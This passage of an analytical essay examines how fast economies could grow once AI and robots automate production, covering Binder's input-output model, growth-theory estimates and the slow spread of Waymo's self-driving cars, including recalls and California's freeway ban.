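Continued growth would shorten that greatly. If output doubled every nine months, it would rise a hundredfold in about five years, from ten million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 to a billion a year at the end of 2035. By then factories would have made about 1.1 billion in total, though some might have worn out. Fewer might be enough, because a robot that worked all 168 hours of the week at human speed would do the work of about four full-time employees. At that rate, about 240 million robots could replace a billion people, and factories would have made that many by the middle of 2034.

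Such growth may not be possible at that scale. At $30,000 each, a billion robots a year would cost $30 trillion, roughly the size of today's American economy. Robots would have to become much cheaper, or the whole economy would have to grow enormously at the same time. If robot production doubled every two years instead, the hundredfold rise would take about 13 years.

Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots still implies fast growth. Starting from 200,000 humanoids a year, output would have to double about every 15 months to make 100 million within ten years, or about every 22 months to make a billion within 20 years. That is close to the pace that Denain and Rivière's method implies for robotic arms in a demand surge. Their figures for humanoids give a shorter timeline. If output reached ten million a year by the end of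 2030 and then doubled every nine months, the total built would pass 100 million about five and a half years after the surge began. If output reached only two million a year by then, it would take about seven years.

The two forecasts may also measure from different starting points. Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate the trend if robots had bodies as good as people's and output was doubling every year. Lee agreed that growth in manufacturing is very predictable once it has started. He had doubts about repairs, and about how long it takes to get from a machine that nearly always works to one that an employer can rely on. He said that Waymo's driving software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years earlier, and that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

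## How fast could an economy grow once robots build robots?

Denain and Rivière's forecast covers robots that people build. If robots could build robots, and also run the mines, power stations and machine shops that supply the parts, production would no longer depend on the size of the human workforce. Today, a country can build a second steelworks in a few years, but it can't produce the workers to run it. Binder points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to staff a large number of extra factories.

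If robots did the work, investment could add labour as well as machinery. Binder calculates that physical output would then double about once a year, with no new technology beyond the AI and the robots.

### What growth theory predicts

Economists call an input accumulable if investment can produce more of it, as it can with machines but not with human workers. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed what standard growth models predict if AI makes labour accumulable too.

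In models where research improves technology, growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger, if extra workers and machines raise output enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu use a published estimate of that difficulty for the United States to calculate that growth accelerates if doubling workers and machines raises output by more than about 60%. Two identical factories should make twice as much as one, so a shortage of land or some other fixed resource would have to be severe to prevent the acceleration.

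They also get explosive growth from a model with no new ideas at all, in which people spend their savings on machines and digital workers. If a digital worker as productive as an average American costs *c* dollars, and people save a share *s* of output, growth exceeds 30% a year when

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu put *c* at about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a mid-range estimate of how much computation a human brain does. People would then have to save 20% of output, about what Western countries have saved in the past. With a high estimate of the brain's computation, *c* rises to $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produced.

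The $15,000 covers only computing. If every digital worker also needed a $30,000 robot body, the required saving rate would rise to about 43%, close to the highest rates in East Asia. The rate would be 27% if each robot worked day and night and did the work of four people.

Economists disagree about how far to trust such models. Reviewing them, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, robustly produces a dramatic rise in growth. Automating research would speed up that rise, but might not be enough to cause it without automated production. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a critique published by the Foundation for American Innovation, predicts an intelligence explosion but forecasts economic growth orders of magnitude below what Davidson or Erdil and Besiroglu consider possible.

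Erdil and Besiroglu also considered nine objections. One of those they found more compelling is that physical tasks may take so long to automate that the gains arrive too gradually to count as explosive. In their example, output rises 10,000-fold over 80 years. That is growth of about 12% a year, below their 30% threshold but still far above any slow forecast. They doubt automation would take that long, and think 30 to 40 years is about the longest it is likely to take. They add that even steady automation would end in a burst of growth, because the last tasks bring most of the gain.

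### Binder's calculation for one good

Binder's method estimates how fast the machinery in today's economy could reproduce itself if labour did not limit it. The method assumes no research, so it avoids the dispute about ideas.

Imagine an economy that makes only one good, a general-purpose machine. It has 100 machines, which together produce 100 new ones a year. Production uses up 30 of these as materials, and another 10 replace machines that wear out. That leaves 60, so net output is 0.6 machines a year for each machine in use. The growth rate is

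growth = share reinvested × net output per unit of capital

If the owners reinvest all 60 machines, the economy grows at a rate of 0.6 a year. New machines start work as soon as they are finished, so growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.6, or about 14 months. If people consume half the net output, growth falls to 0.3 and doubling takes 28 months. If each machine needed a human operator and there were only 100 operators, the 101st machine would stand idle and growth would stop.

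Delays matter more the faster the economy grows. Suppose the owners reinvest everything but each new machine takes six months to install. The machines starting work at any moment were made six months earlier, when the economy was smaller. The growth rate falls from 0.6 to 0.47 per year, and the economy doubles in about 18 months. With a two-year delay, it doubles in about 26 months.

### The calculation for 402 industries

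A real economy needs steel, electricity, lorries and thousands of other things in the right proportions. Binder takes those proportions from the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project America's steel needs for 1950, and was correct to within a couple of percentage points.

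Binder explains the method in a technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He first works out how much each industry needs in materials, equipment and buildings per dollar of output, and how much of the equipment and buildings wears out each year. He adds the roads, water systems and public power plants that firms depend on.

He then replaces the workers in every industry with computing, in proportion to the industry's wage bill, and with robots, in proportion to the part of that bill that pays for physical work. He counts a $30,000 robot as about four full-time employees. A server with its share of a data centre costs $425,000 and replaces 130 workers, if matching a brain takes the amount of computation that Erdil and Besiroglu also used. He adds robot and chip manufacturing to the table as two more industries, since the robots and chips have to be made too.

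Finally, he looks for the fastest rate at which every industry can grow together. If steel output grew more slowly than the rest, other industries would soon have to wait for steel. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the best mix. In symbols, the calculation finds the largest growth rate *g* for which some list of industry outputs *x* satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here *Ax* is the materials that industries use up, *Dx* is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and *gBx* is the new equipment that lets every industry grow at rate *g*, with nothing left for consumers.

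Construction rises from 4.7% of output today to 19.5% in the resulting economy, and machinery rises from 1.1% to 17.1%. Restaurants and hospitals almost disappear because robots don't need them.

The table gives doubling times in months as Binder adds one obstacle after another. The columns differ in how many hours a week factories run.

| Included in the calculation | Today's hours | Day and night, with maintenance stops | Every hour of the week |
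|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and chips | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume roughly half of output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

In his AI Frontiers article, Binder sums this up as a doubling roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. He also writes that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That figure appears to leave out the delays and the more expensive energy, since his fuller calculation gives 26 months for factories that run day and night.

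The result isn't specific to the United States. A rougher version for other rich countries gives doubling times from about a year in France to 1.8 years in Germany. The cost of robots matters more than Binder's article suggests. In his series, with factories running day and night, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to a still very fast 18, though the article says such an increase would not significantly affect growth.

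Other assumptions make the estimate too slow. A robot economy would not need offices, payroll departments or cabs for drivers. It would also do better with cheaper machines that wear out sooner than with machines that last 30 years, because if output doubled every year, a 30-year machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life. Old production methods might also come back. The same calculation for 1947 gives more than twice the growth rate it gives for 2017, because American factories then used more workers and less equipment. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder combines such changes and gets a doubling time of four to eight months. He calls these changes a "grab bag" of effects, each with its own uncertainties, and the one-year figure has better support.

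A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that factories for the most advanced chips might be too complex to double every year, however much investors spent. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy would need, and that starting more plants early could make up for long building times. He admitted that he hadn't looked into chip-making in detail and that his data might include it in a larger industry. This is a real weakness, because the tables show how many dollars of chip-making equipment a plant needs but not whether the few specialised suppliers can double their output in a year.

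### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy could not start doubling every year as soon as robots worked, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder models the transition in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using an imaginary planner who decides where to invest and must keep consumption at or above its present level.

Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, since both industries start small. Of the industries that matter for growth, power takes the longest to double, because it is already a large part of the economy and needs a lot of equipment. Binder therefore uses utilities, mainly electricity, as his measure of the whole economy. At today's factory hours, their output first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 1.9 years later. If factories run day and night, those times fall to 2.4 and 1.4 years. Adding a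 six-month construction delay and a saving rate of 50% raises them to 4.3 and 2.3 years.

The first four years would look like an enormous investment boom. Doubling the power supply in 4.3 years means growth of about 17% a year, below the usual threshold for explosive growth but far above normal American growth. Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and building workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, and more people might work in factories until there were enough robots to do the work.

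A small group of determined investors could start the transition without a planner who commands the whole economy, as long as their robots could do every job in the supply chain and nobody stopped them. In a simpler version of the model, investors divert a fixed share of GDP into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they divert 13%, and in about twelve years if they divert only 0.1%.

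Binder warns that real investors may take time to react and construction delays may be longer while builders learn to use robots. On the other hand, companies may have built many more automated factories by the time AI can run them all. He counts the four years from when AI can do every task in production, so they don't include the time it takes to reach that point.

### Robot factories and nanotechnology

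Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought note expects growth to keep accelerating long after this point. In their account, AI would first direct human workers, and robot factories would follow once people were working as productively as they could. Together, the factories could build more of everything in their network, including the machines that make parts for other machines, though no single robot would copy itself.

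The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot factories could at first double in about a year. In one method, they divide the value of the equipment in American manufacturing, $5.4 trillion in 2022, by the $2.6 trillion of value that manufacturers added that year, which gives a doubling time of about two years. They shorten this to a year or less because automated factories could run all night and superhuman AI might manage them two to four times as productively.

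Their other method uses the time a robot takes to pay for itself. A labourer earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that worked three times as many hours, twice as productively, would do $240,000 of work. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory's owners usually spread that cost over many years. To double the number of robots in one year, somebody has to pay for a new factory that year. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace expensive engineers.

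The agreement with Binder is weaker support than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with pointing them to the first method and say they put less weight on the second. Their summary also changes from about a year in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to fall as manufacturers learn. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a certain number of times. That number is about three for the American economy as a whole, and they think it would be between one and five for robots. If robots cost half as much to make, the number of robots can double in half the time. The table starts with a doubling time of one year and applies this rule until doubling takes less than a week.

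| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Years until robots double in under a week | Increase in the number of robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64-fold |
| 3 | 6 | 260,000-fold |
| 5 | 10 | 1 billion-fold |

Energy would eventually limit growth on this scale. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots if each used 100 watts, as a human body does. Binder assumes a kilowatt per robot, which lowers the limit to 10 trillion. If the process started with a million robots, the robot population would stay within both limits in the top two rows of the table, but in the bottom row it would exceed both before the doubling time fell below a week.

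The last stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things to order. Small objects are quicker to build, partly because they have more surface for their mass and can take in materials faster. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the maximum speed from how quickly populations of living things double. Some bacteria double in hours but may be too simple to rebuild an industrial economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

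These comparisons are much weaker than the estimate for the first robot factories. Laboratory flies and rats live on food that somebody else has grown, and they don't make steel or computer chips. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder offers a better test by estimating how quickly a solar power system could produce the energy needed to build another. He designs one for speed, with panels of thin plastic film that only have to last a year. The system, including the factories that make it, could double in ten days to a month. Nanotechnology wouldn't shorten the doubling time by much if it still had to store power overnight and send it long distances. If it used power where the sunlight fell, Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

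His result supports "weeks" only for energy, and the design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale. He thinks robots and silicon chips might be harder to speed up because they need long supply chains.

### Tasks that only people can do

Binder's yearly doubling assumes that machines can do every task in production. Any tasks left to people would be weak links.

Binder replies that people could move to whatever tasks remained. If machines took over 19 tasks in 20, everyone who used to do those 19 could do the twentieth. That task would have 20 times as many workers, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of them. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects engineers to have automated most of the remaining tasks by then.

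The reply is sound as arithmetic, and in one way cautious, because it assumes that more of one task can't make up for less of another. Erdil and Besiroglu use a more general formula. If people do a share *f* of tasks, machines make the others almost free, and everyone moves to the remaining human tasks, output can rise by a factor of

(1 / f)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Binder's 20-fold limit is the case where σ is zero.

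| Share of tasks that stay human | Limit at σ = 0 | Limit at σ = 0.3 | Limit at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times | 72 times | 400 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 7 times | 16 times |
| 66% | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |

The bottom row uses Barnett's estimate of the share of tasks that can't be done remotely, so it shows that automating computer work alone falls far short of an industrial explosion. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth might well not happen if a quarter of tasks stayed human and σ were about a third, values that allow an eightfold rise.

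The 5% share of tasks left to humans is a guess, and so is the assumption that people could move freely. Lee expects the last human tasks to be scattered all over the world. If only half of the displaced workers could take up those tasks, the limit would be about ten times today's output. However, the 5% includes only human tasks in places such as factories, mines and building sites, because the industrial core can grow without childminders or lawyers.

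### Energy and minerals

Limits on physical resources must eventually stop growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Without any gains in efficiency, output could rise somewhat less than a hundredfold before land ran out. A hundredfold rise takes about 18 years at 30% a year, or less than seven if output doubles every year. These limits would therefore allow explosive growth, but would end it within a couple of decades unless technology improved.

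Ores limit growth less than fuel does. In Binder's model, the economy doubles in about 11 months if factories run day and night. If mining the same amount of copper, nickel, lead and zinc took ten times as much equipment, the doubling time would barely change, but a tenfold increase for oil and gas would lengthen it to 20 months. Binder expects mining the four metals to need only two or three times as much equipment over the first several doublings, and iron ore is plentiful.

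Binder estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Switching to solar power with batteries, at the costs expected in 2030, brings the doubling time to about 18 months, and nuclear power to about 17. The solar estimate includes only four hours of storage. When a reader objected that this was far too little for reliable power, Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive. Clean energy could therefore slow growth more than these figures suggest, but the obstacle would have to be several times larger still to stretch the doubling time to ten years.

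### Who would want so much output?

Another reader asked Binder who would buy it all, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that doubled every year would still reach that level in under four years.

Beyond that, growth requires people to want something new. Other readers suggested that demand could come from arms races or from projects to remake the world for an ideology or a religion. Binder also expects rivalry to keep investment high. If two countries start with equal industry and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice as much industry as the second after two years. Governments that feared each other might therefore keep building after their citizens had enough. In a peaceful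 world, people might prefer to stop, so the demand objection is stronger against the later doublings than against the first few.

### Why GDP might rise less

Binder doesn't convert his results into GDP, because prices would change radically if machines made nearly everything. He also argues that physical output is a better guide than GDP to military power, employment and material abundance.

The two measures could differ greatly. Suppose consumers initially split their spending equally between manufactured goods and services that only people can provide. Suppose also that goods output doubles every year, services grow by 2% a year, and σ between goods and services is 0.5.

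| Year | Goods (start = 1) | GDP (start = 1) | GDP growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.35 | 35% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.65 | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.87 | 13% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.13 | 5% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.44 | 2% |

After ten years the economy makes a thousand times as many goods, and GDP has not even tripled. This is cost disease again.

However, the example leaves out investment, which would make up most of the output in Binder's economy. GDP includes new robots and factories. If half of all spending went to new machines in a year when machine output doubled, GDP would rise by about 50% even if everything else stayed the same. GDP would grow slowly during an industrial explosion only if people spent most of their money on human services and relatively little on machines. That could happen after the main building boom, but probably not during it.

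Statisticians might also miss some of the growth. Erdil and Besiroglu note that official agencies are often slow to include new kinds of product, but doubt that this would hide explosive growth, because past revisions to GDP in rich countries show little consistent bias and the agencies would have strong reasons to adapt.

### How likely is it?

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a repost of an interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo (2026) comments that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". The objection is correct, because an input-output table can show how much steel a robot factory needs, but not whether or when anyone will build a robot that can repair the steelworks.

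Binder partly concedes this. He writes that a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation won't happen, which may be right but is "a claim about technology rather than economics". He is more confident about politics, and expects regulation to slow robots down without stopping them, because a country that allowed them would soon be far richer than its neighbours. Erdil and Besiroglu support him with a historical example. During the Industrial Revolution, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got machines, blueprints and workers out, and by the 1840s the government had given up. This shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country would let robots cover its own land with factories.

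Estimates of the likelihood rest mostly on judgement. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They report that Davidson gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. They warn against confidence in their own figure because it relies on growth models in conditions where nobody has tested them.

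## Once a machine works, how long until it is widely used?

Binder's four-year estimate starts on the day AI can do every task in production. At that point, customers and regulators must still accept the machines, and someone must fit them into places designed for people. Self-driving cars are the largest test so far of how long this takes for AI that does non-computer work. Engineers first raced them in 2004, and in late 2026 they still cover fewer than one in 10,000 miles driven on American roads.

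### Self-driving cars from 2004 to 2026

In March 2004 the defence agency DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could finish a course of about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best went just over seven miles. Five vehicles completed a similar course the next year, and in 2007 six finished a race through mock city streets. Google hired some of the engineers and started its own project, now called Waymo, in 2009.

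Industry leaders predicted that self-driving cars would arrive years earlier than they did. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people could experience self-driving cars within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the general public in October 2020, three years after Brin's deadline, and only around Phoenix. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in robotaxis in 2025, at first with an employee on board.

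Waymo has grown quickly since. It gave about 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It expands one area at a time. In October, for example, it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five cities (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

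Most of Waymo's rides are in California, where the company reports its figures to the state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 rides a week there in September, up 50% in a year. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter, nearly half of them with no passenger. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year. Even if Waymo's national mileage were twice its California mileage, its share would be below one in 10,000. That share would take 21 years to reach half of all driving if it grew 50% a year, or 12 years if it doubled every year.

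Only part of the 22 years since the first race counts as diffusion. Engineers spent most of the first 16 years getting the cars to work, and the cars spread from one metropolitan area to 15 cities only in the last six. Development continued after the service opened, because a car that works in Phoenix may not work in snow or on a freeway. Waymo's Californian passengers, for example, couldn't take a freeway until November 2025.

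### From 99% to 99.99%

According to Lee, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, which is far from good enough for a taxi. If every ride includes 100 moments when the car could make a mistake, a car that handles 99% of them correctly completes only 37% of its rides without a mistake, while one that handles 99.99% correctly completes 99%. Getting from 99% to 99.99% requires cutting mistakes a hundredfold, or halving them between six and seven times. At one halving every 18 months, that takes about ten years.

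Later halvings can also be harder, because the remaining mistakes are rarer. If 100 test cars each drive 100 miles a day, a mistake that happens once in a thousand miles will turn up about ten times a day, but one that happens once in a million miles will turn up only about every three months. The essay *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Waymo with AlphaZero, a program that played chess better than any human after three hours of practice against itself. AlphaZero could play whole games inside a computer, whereas Waymo had to test each stage of its development on real roads.

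A mistake may take a long time to fix even after it is found. Waymo updated its software and recalled 3,067 vehicles because they had failed to stop for school buses. Some of its cars kept passing stopped buses anyway, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

It also takes a long time to prove that a self-driving car is safe. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles. A company would have to drive its cars about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse than that. Waymo's total passed 270 million miles in June 2026, 17 years after the project began. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that even this record is hard to interpret, because the software and vehicles keep changing. Miles driven by an older version may be weak evidence of how safe the current one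 is.

Still, Waymo's safety record is good. By the company's figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The advantage varied by city, so a good record in one place is an uncertain guide to the next. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

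Part of this reliability comes from people. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's remote staff in California helped a stopped car about once every 200 miles in the third quarter. Collisions, including minor ones, happened about once every 170,000 miles. The cars have become very good at avoiding collisions, but they still need help hundreds of times as often as they collide.

As the service grows, rare mistakes also happen more often. If 99.99% of rides go well, half a million rides a week still include 50 that don't. To keep the weekly number of failures constant, Waymo has to halve its failure rate every time it doubles its rides. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for as they enter more cities.

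### How regulators respond to rare mistakes

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure south of San Francisco. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city where it offered them. It said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

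This was the second nationwide pause of the year. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents and updated the software before resuming them at the end of July, as Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*. The cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least eight more times between October 1 and November 6. Waymo has since recalled more than 4,400 cars, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

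California's decision is compatible with the crash figures, which show that the cars rarely hurt anyone, because the department was judging one recurring mistake that could kill a road worker. No state would ban human drivers from freeways because three of them drove into roadworks, but Waymo's cars share much of their software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in thousands. That gives a regulator good reason to stop them all, and the same would be true of a million robots running one model. Shared software also lets a successful fix reach the whole fleet at once, which is impossible with human drivers.

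Reimer expects the public to demand more of robotaxis as they spread. He told Sataua that matching human drivers is a reasonable starting point, but that a company that wants to expand has to be "magnitudes safer". Companies also need local approval. Washington's city council split 3–3 in November over permits for driverless testing, which stalled Waymo's planned launch there, according to *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

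### Costs, old equipment and old buildings

Machines that pose little danger to the public can also be slow to spread. The Starship campus delivery robots that Lee cites travel at only four miles an hour, so they are much less likely than a car to hurt anyone. They already worked six years before his debate with Cotra but are still not everywhere, perhaps because repairs and human help use up a thin profit.

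A robot can look finished to a customer years before anyone can make money from thousands of them, because even a little human help can make the business unprofitable. Suppose a robot earns $3 per delivery, and a worker paid $20 an hour spends five minutes per trip loading, rescuing or repairing it. The labour costs $1.67, more than half the revenue, leaving $1.33 before the company has paid for the robot. Cutting the five minutes to one would leave $2.67.

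Existing equipment slows adoption too, because owners can keep using machines they have already paid for cheaply. Americans own nearly 300 million cars and light trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year. If every new one drove itself starting tomorrow, replacing the existing ones would take about 18 years at that rate. Robotaxis could shorten this, since one car serves many people. Waymo's fleet of a little over 4,000 cars averages about 18 rides per car a day.

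Workplaces can be harder to replace than machines. When American factories first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the same shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, after owners had built factories with a small motor on each machine and arranged the machines in the order of the work. The gains from robots might be delayed in the same way. Binder expects AI workers to spread more like skilled labourers arriving in the economy than like cars or trains, which suggests that they could start in today's workplaces. But he also points out that those workplaces demand dexterity only because people designed them for human hands. A robot that fits into an old factory can start soon, but the more productive factories, with tools mounted directly on robot arms, still have to be built.

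### Knowledge that nobody has written down

An AI can read every manual and still lack some of what experienced workers know. *Lab vs. Life* reports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that organisations hold much of their knowledge in unwritten habits (economists call this tacit knowledge) and that companies keep some of the rest secret.

In Cotra and Lee, Lee doubts that anyone could quickly restart the world's chip plants if all their workers vanished, because he says thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

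Cotra expects companies to have trained AI on this knowledge by then, and AI to work out the rest by trial and error. Lee questioned whether the training would be so profitable. A plant that replaced its workers would save their salaries but might not make chips much faster, since he assumed that most routine work in these plants was already automatic and that people were there largely to fix the machines. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and attempts to build plants in America have run short of trained workers. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but wondered whether the hard-to-transfer expertise was what kept companies from building them.

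The thought experiment exaggerates the problem, because the experts vanish without teaching anyone. In practice they could work beside the machines for years while cameras and sensors recorded what they did. Cotra's point about training is therefore strong for chip plants, where enormous sums are at stake. It is weaker for the thousands of small suppliers behind them, which have less reason to pay for such training. The magazine's editor raised this point in the debate, and Cotra said she expected general-purpose robots to cover those suppliers. That answer depends mostly on AI's ability to learn by experiment, which can be slow because a wafer can take around three months to pass through an advanced chip plant. An AI could run many experiments in parallel and stop the failures early, but it would still have to wait for some results.

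### AI that organises its own adoption

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that a capable AI could remove many of these delays itself. A company that wanted computers had to find technicians, security experts and specialised software. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander imagines a company signing a contract with an AI firm and the AI starting to connect itself to the company's systems the next day. The AI could even plan staff training. Self-driving cars offer little evidence about this, because nobody had such an AI while Waymo was expanding.

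For a physical business, an AI could prepare permit applications, redesign the factory floor and negotiate with suppliers. It could also interview experienced workers and record what they know. But it couldn't cast the deciding vote on Washington's council or replace an old building overnight.

Fast forecasters also expect those who delay automation to fall behind their competitors. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander supposes that full automation gives a country growth of 50% a year and half-hearted automation 25%. He calls a delay of more than a year or so "slow-motion national suicide" if China is also close to superintelligence. If the two countries start equal, the faster one is 20% larger after one year and 73% larger after three. That would put a government under severe pressure, though one year's delay would hardly be fatal. The pressure depends on officials believing the growth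 forecasts before the growth happens.

Binder applies the same reasoning to American states. If one state's rules keep robots out, he writes, factories will move to a neighboring state. Evidence from robotaxis partly supports him. Tesla has expanded quickly in Texas and Florida and has more robotaxis registered in Texas than Waymo does, according to Faisal. But when California banned Waymo from its freeways, Waymo stopped freeway rides in the other states as well. A company with one brand and one software system may not want to take advantage of the most permissive rules, especially while it is trying to regain the strictest regulator's approval. Unlike a taxi service, though, a factory can move to another state and still sell its products in the old one.

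The fast side's best precedent is wartime industry. The American government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run in Michigan, and three years later the plant was producing a bomber an hour. Alexander attributes this to almost unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's experience of building and staffing factories. He expects a superintelligence to obtain all of these. In *AI 2027*, AI does in one year what took three in the 1940s. Alexander says he is sceptical of that but can object only on the basis of "vague heuristics".

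Binder argues that slow adoption can postpone an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He writes that nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years make little difference. This is reasonable if slow adoption only delays the start of the growth, but it can also spread the growth over more years. If automation eventually makes an economy ten times as large, the economy grows about 26% a year when adoption takes ten years, and about 8% when it takes 30.

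Binder's model of a separate robot economy gives a better answer. That economy could outgrow the rest without every existing firm having to change. It would need permission and suitable robots, but few outside customers at first. Slow adoption by hospitals, restaurants and homeowners would then hold back GDP much more than it would hold back the production of steel or robots.

### Does an estimate for office work apply to robots?

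In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander also estimates the delay for knowledge work. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it actually does half of them. In June 2026 he gave a 25% chance that this gap would be less than three years and a 50% chance that it would be less than ten.

Alexander starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He halves this for AI because it has so far spread faster in nearly every way. For example, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did at the same stage. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt such comparisons. *Lab vs. Life* cites a survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that their use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are out of date, because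 people now rely on AI much more. But the difference between how many people use AI and how much work it does still matters for Alexander's estimate. The gap he is estimating closes only when AI does the jobs, and many people can use a tool without handing much of their work over to it.

Alexander thinks regulation is the main reason the gap between a working machine and its wide use might last longer than three years, and almost the only reason it might last longer than ten. He is reassured by Waymo, which he estimates regulation delayed by only about five years. He also expects AI to start in jobs that need no government approval, and its record there to lead to approval elsewhere.

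That last argument also applies to some physical work. A robot in a fenced-off warehouse or a mine can make mistakes without endangering the public, and a dropped box does far less harm than a car crash. Employers there might accept 99% reliability if a person could handle the rest cheaply. The history of self-driving cars probably overstates how long adoption would take in such places. It may be a better guide to nursing, childcare and home repairs, where a robot would work around people it could hurt.

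Physical work should take longer in other ways. An office already has computers and an internet connection, so a new AI worker can start as soon as a data centre has room for it, whereas somebody has to build, deliver and maintain each robot. On Denain and Rivière's path, it would take about six and a half years from the start of a surge in demand to have enough robots to replace a billion workers, even if output doubles every nine months after the surge begins. Permits, training and factory redesign could go on during those years, so the delays would partly overlap. Robots could therefore become widely used in factories and warehouses within ten years, but only if production grows very fast and the robots need little supervision.

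In most of his scenarios, Alexander also expects AI smarter than the best humans to arrive before the gap closes. His median estimate is that it will arrive four years after AI can do most knowledge work. A superhuman AI engineer could then work on whatever was delaying the robots. This would help most with design and planning, and less with public trust or the time needed to build a safety record.

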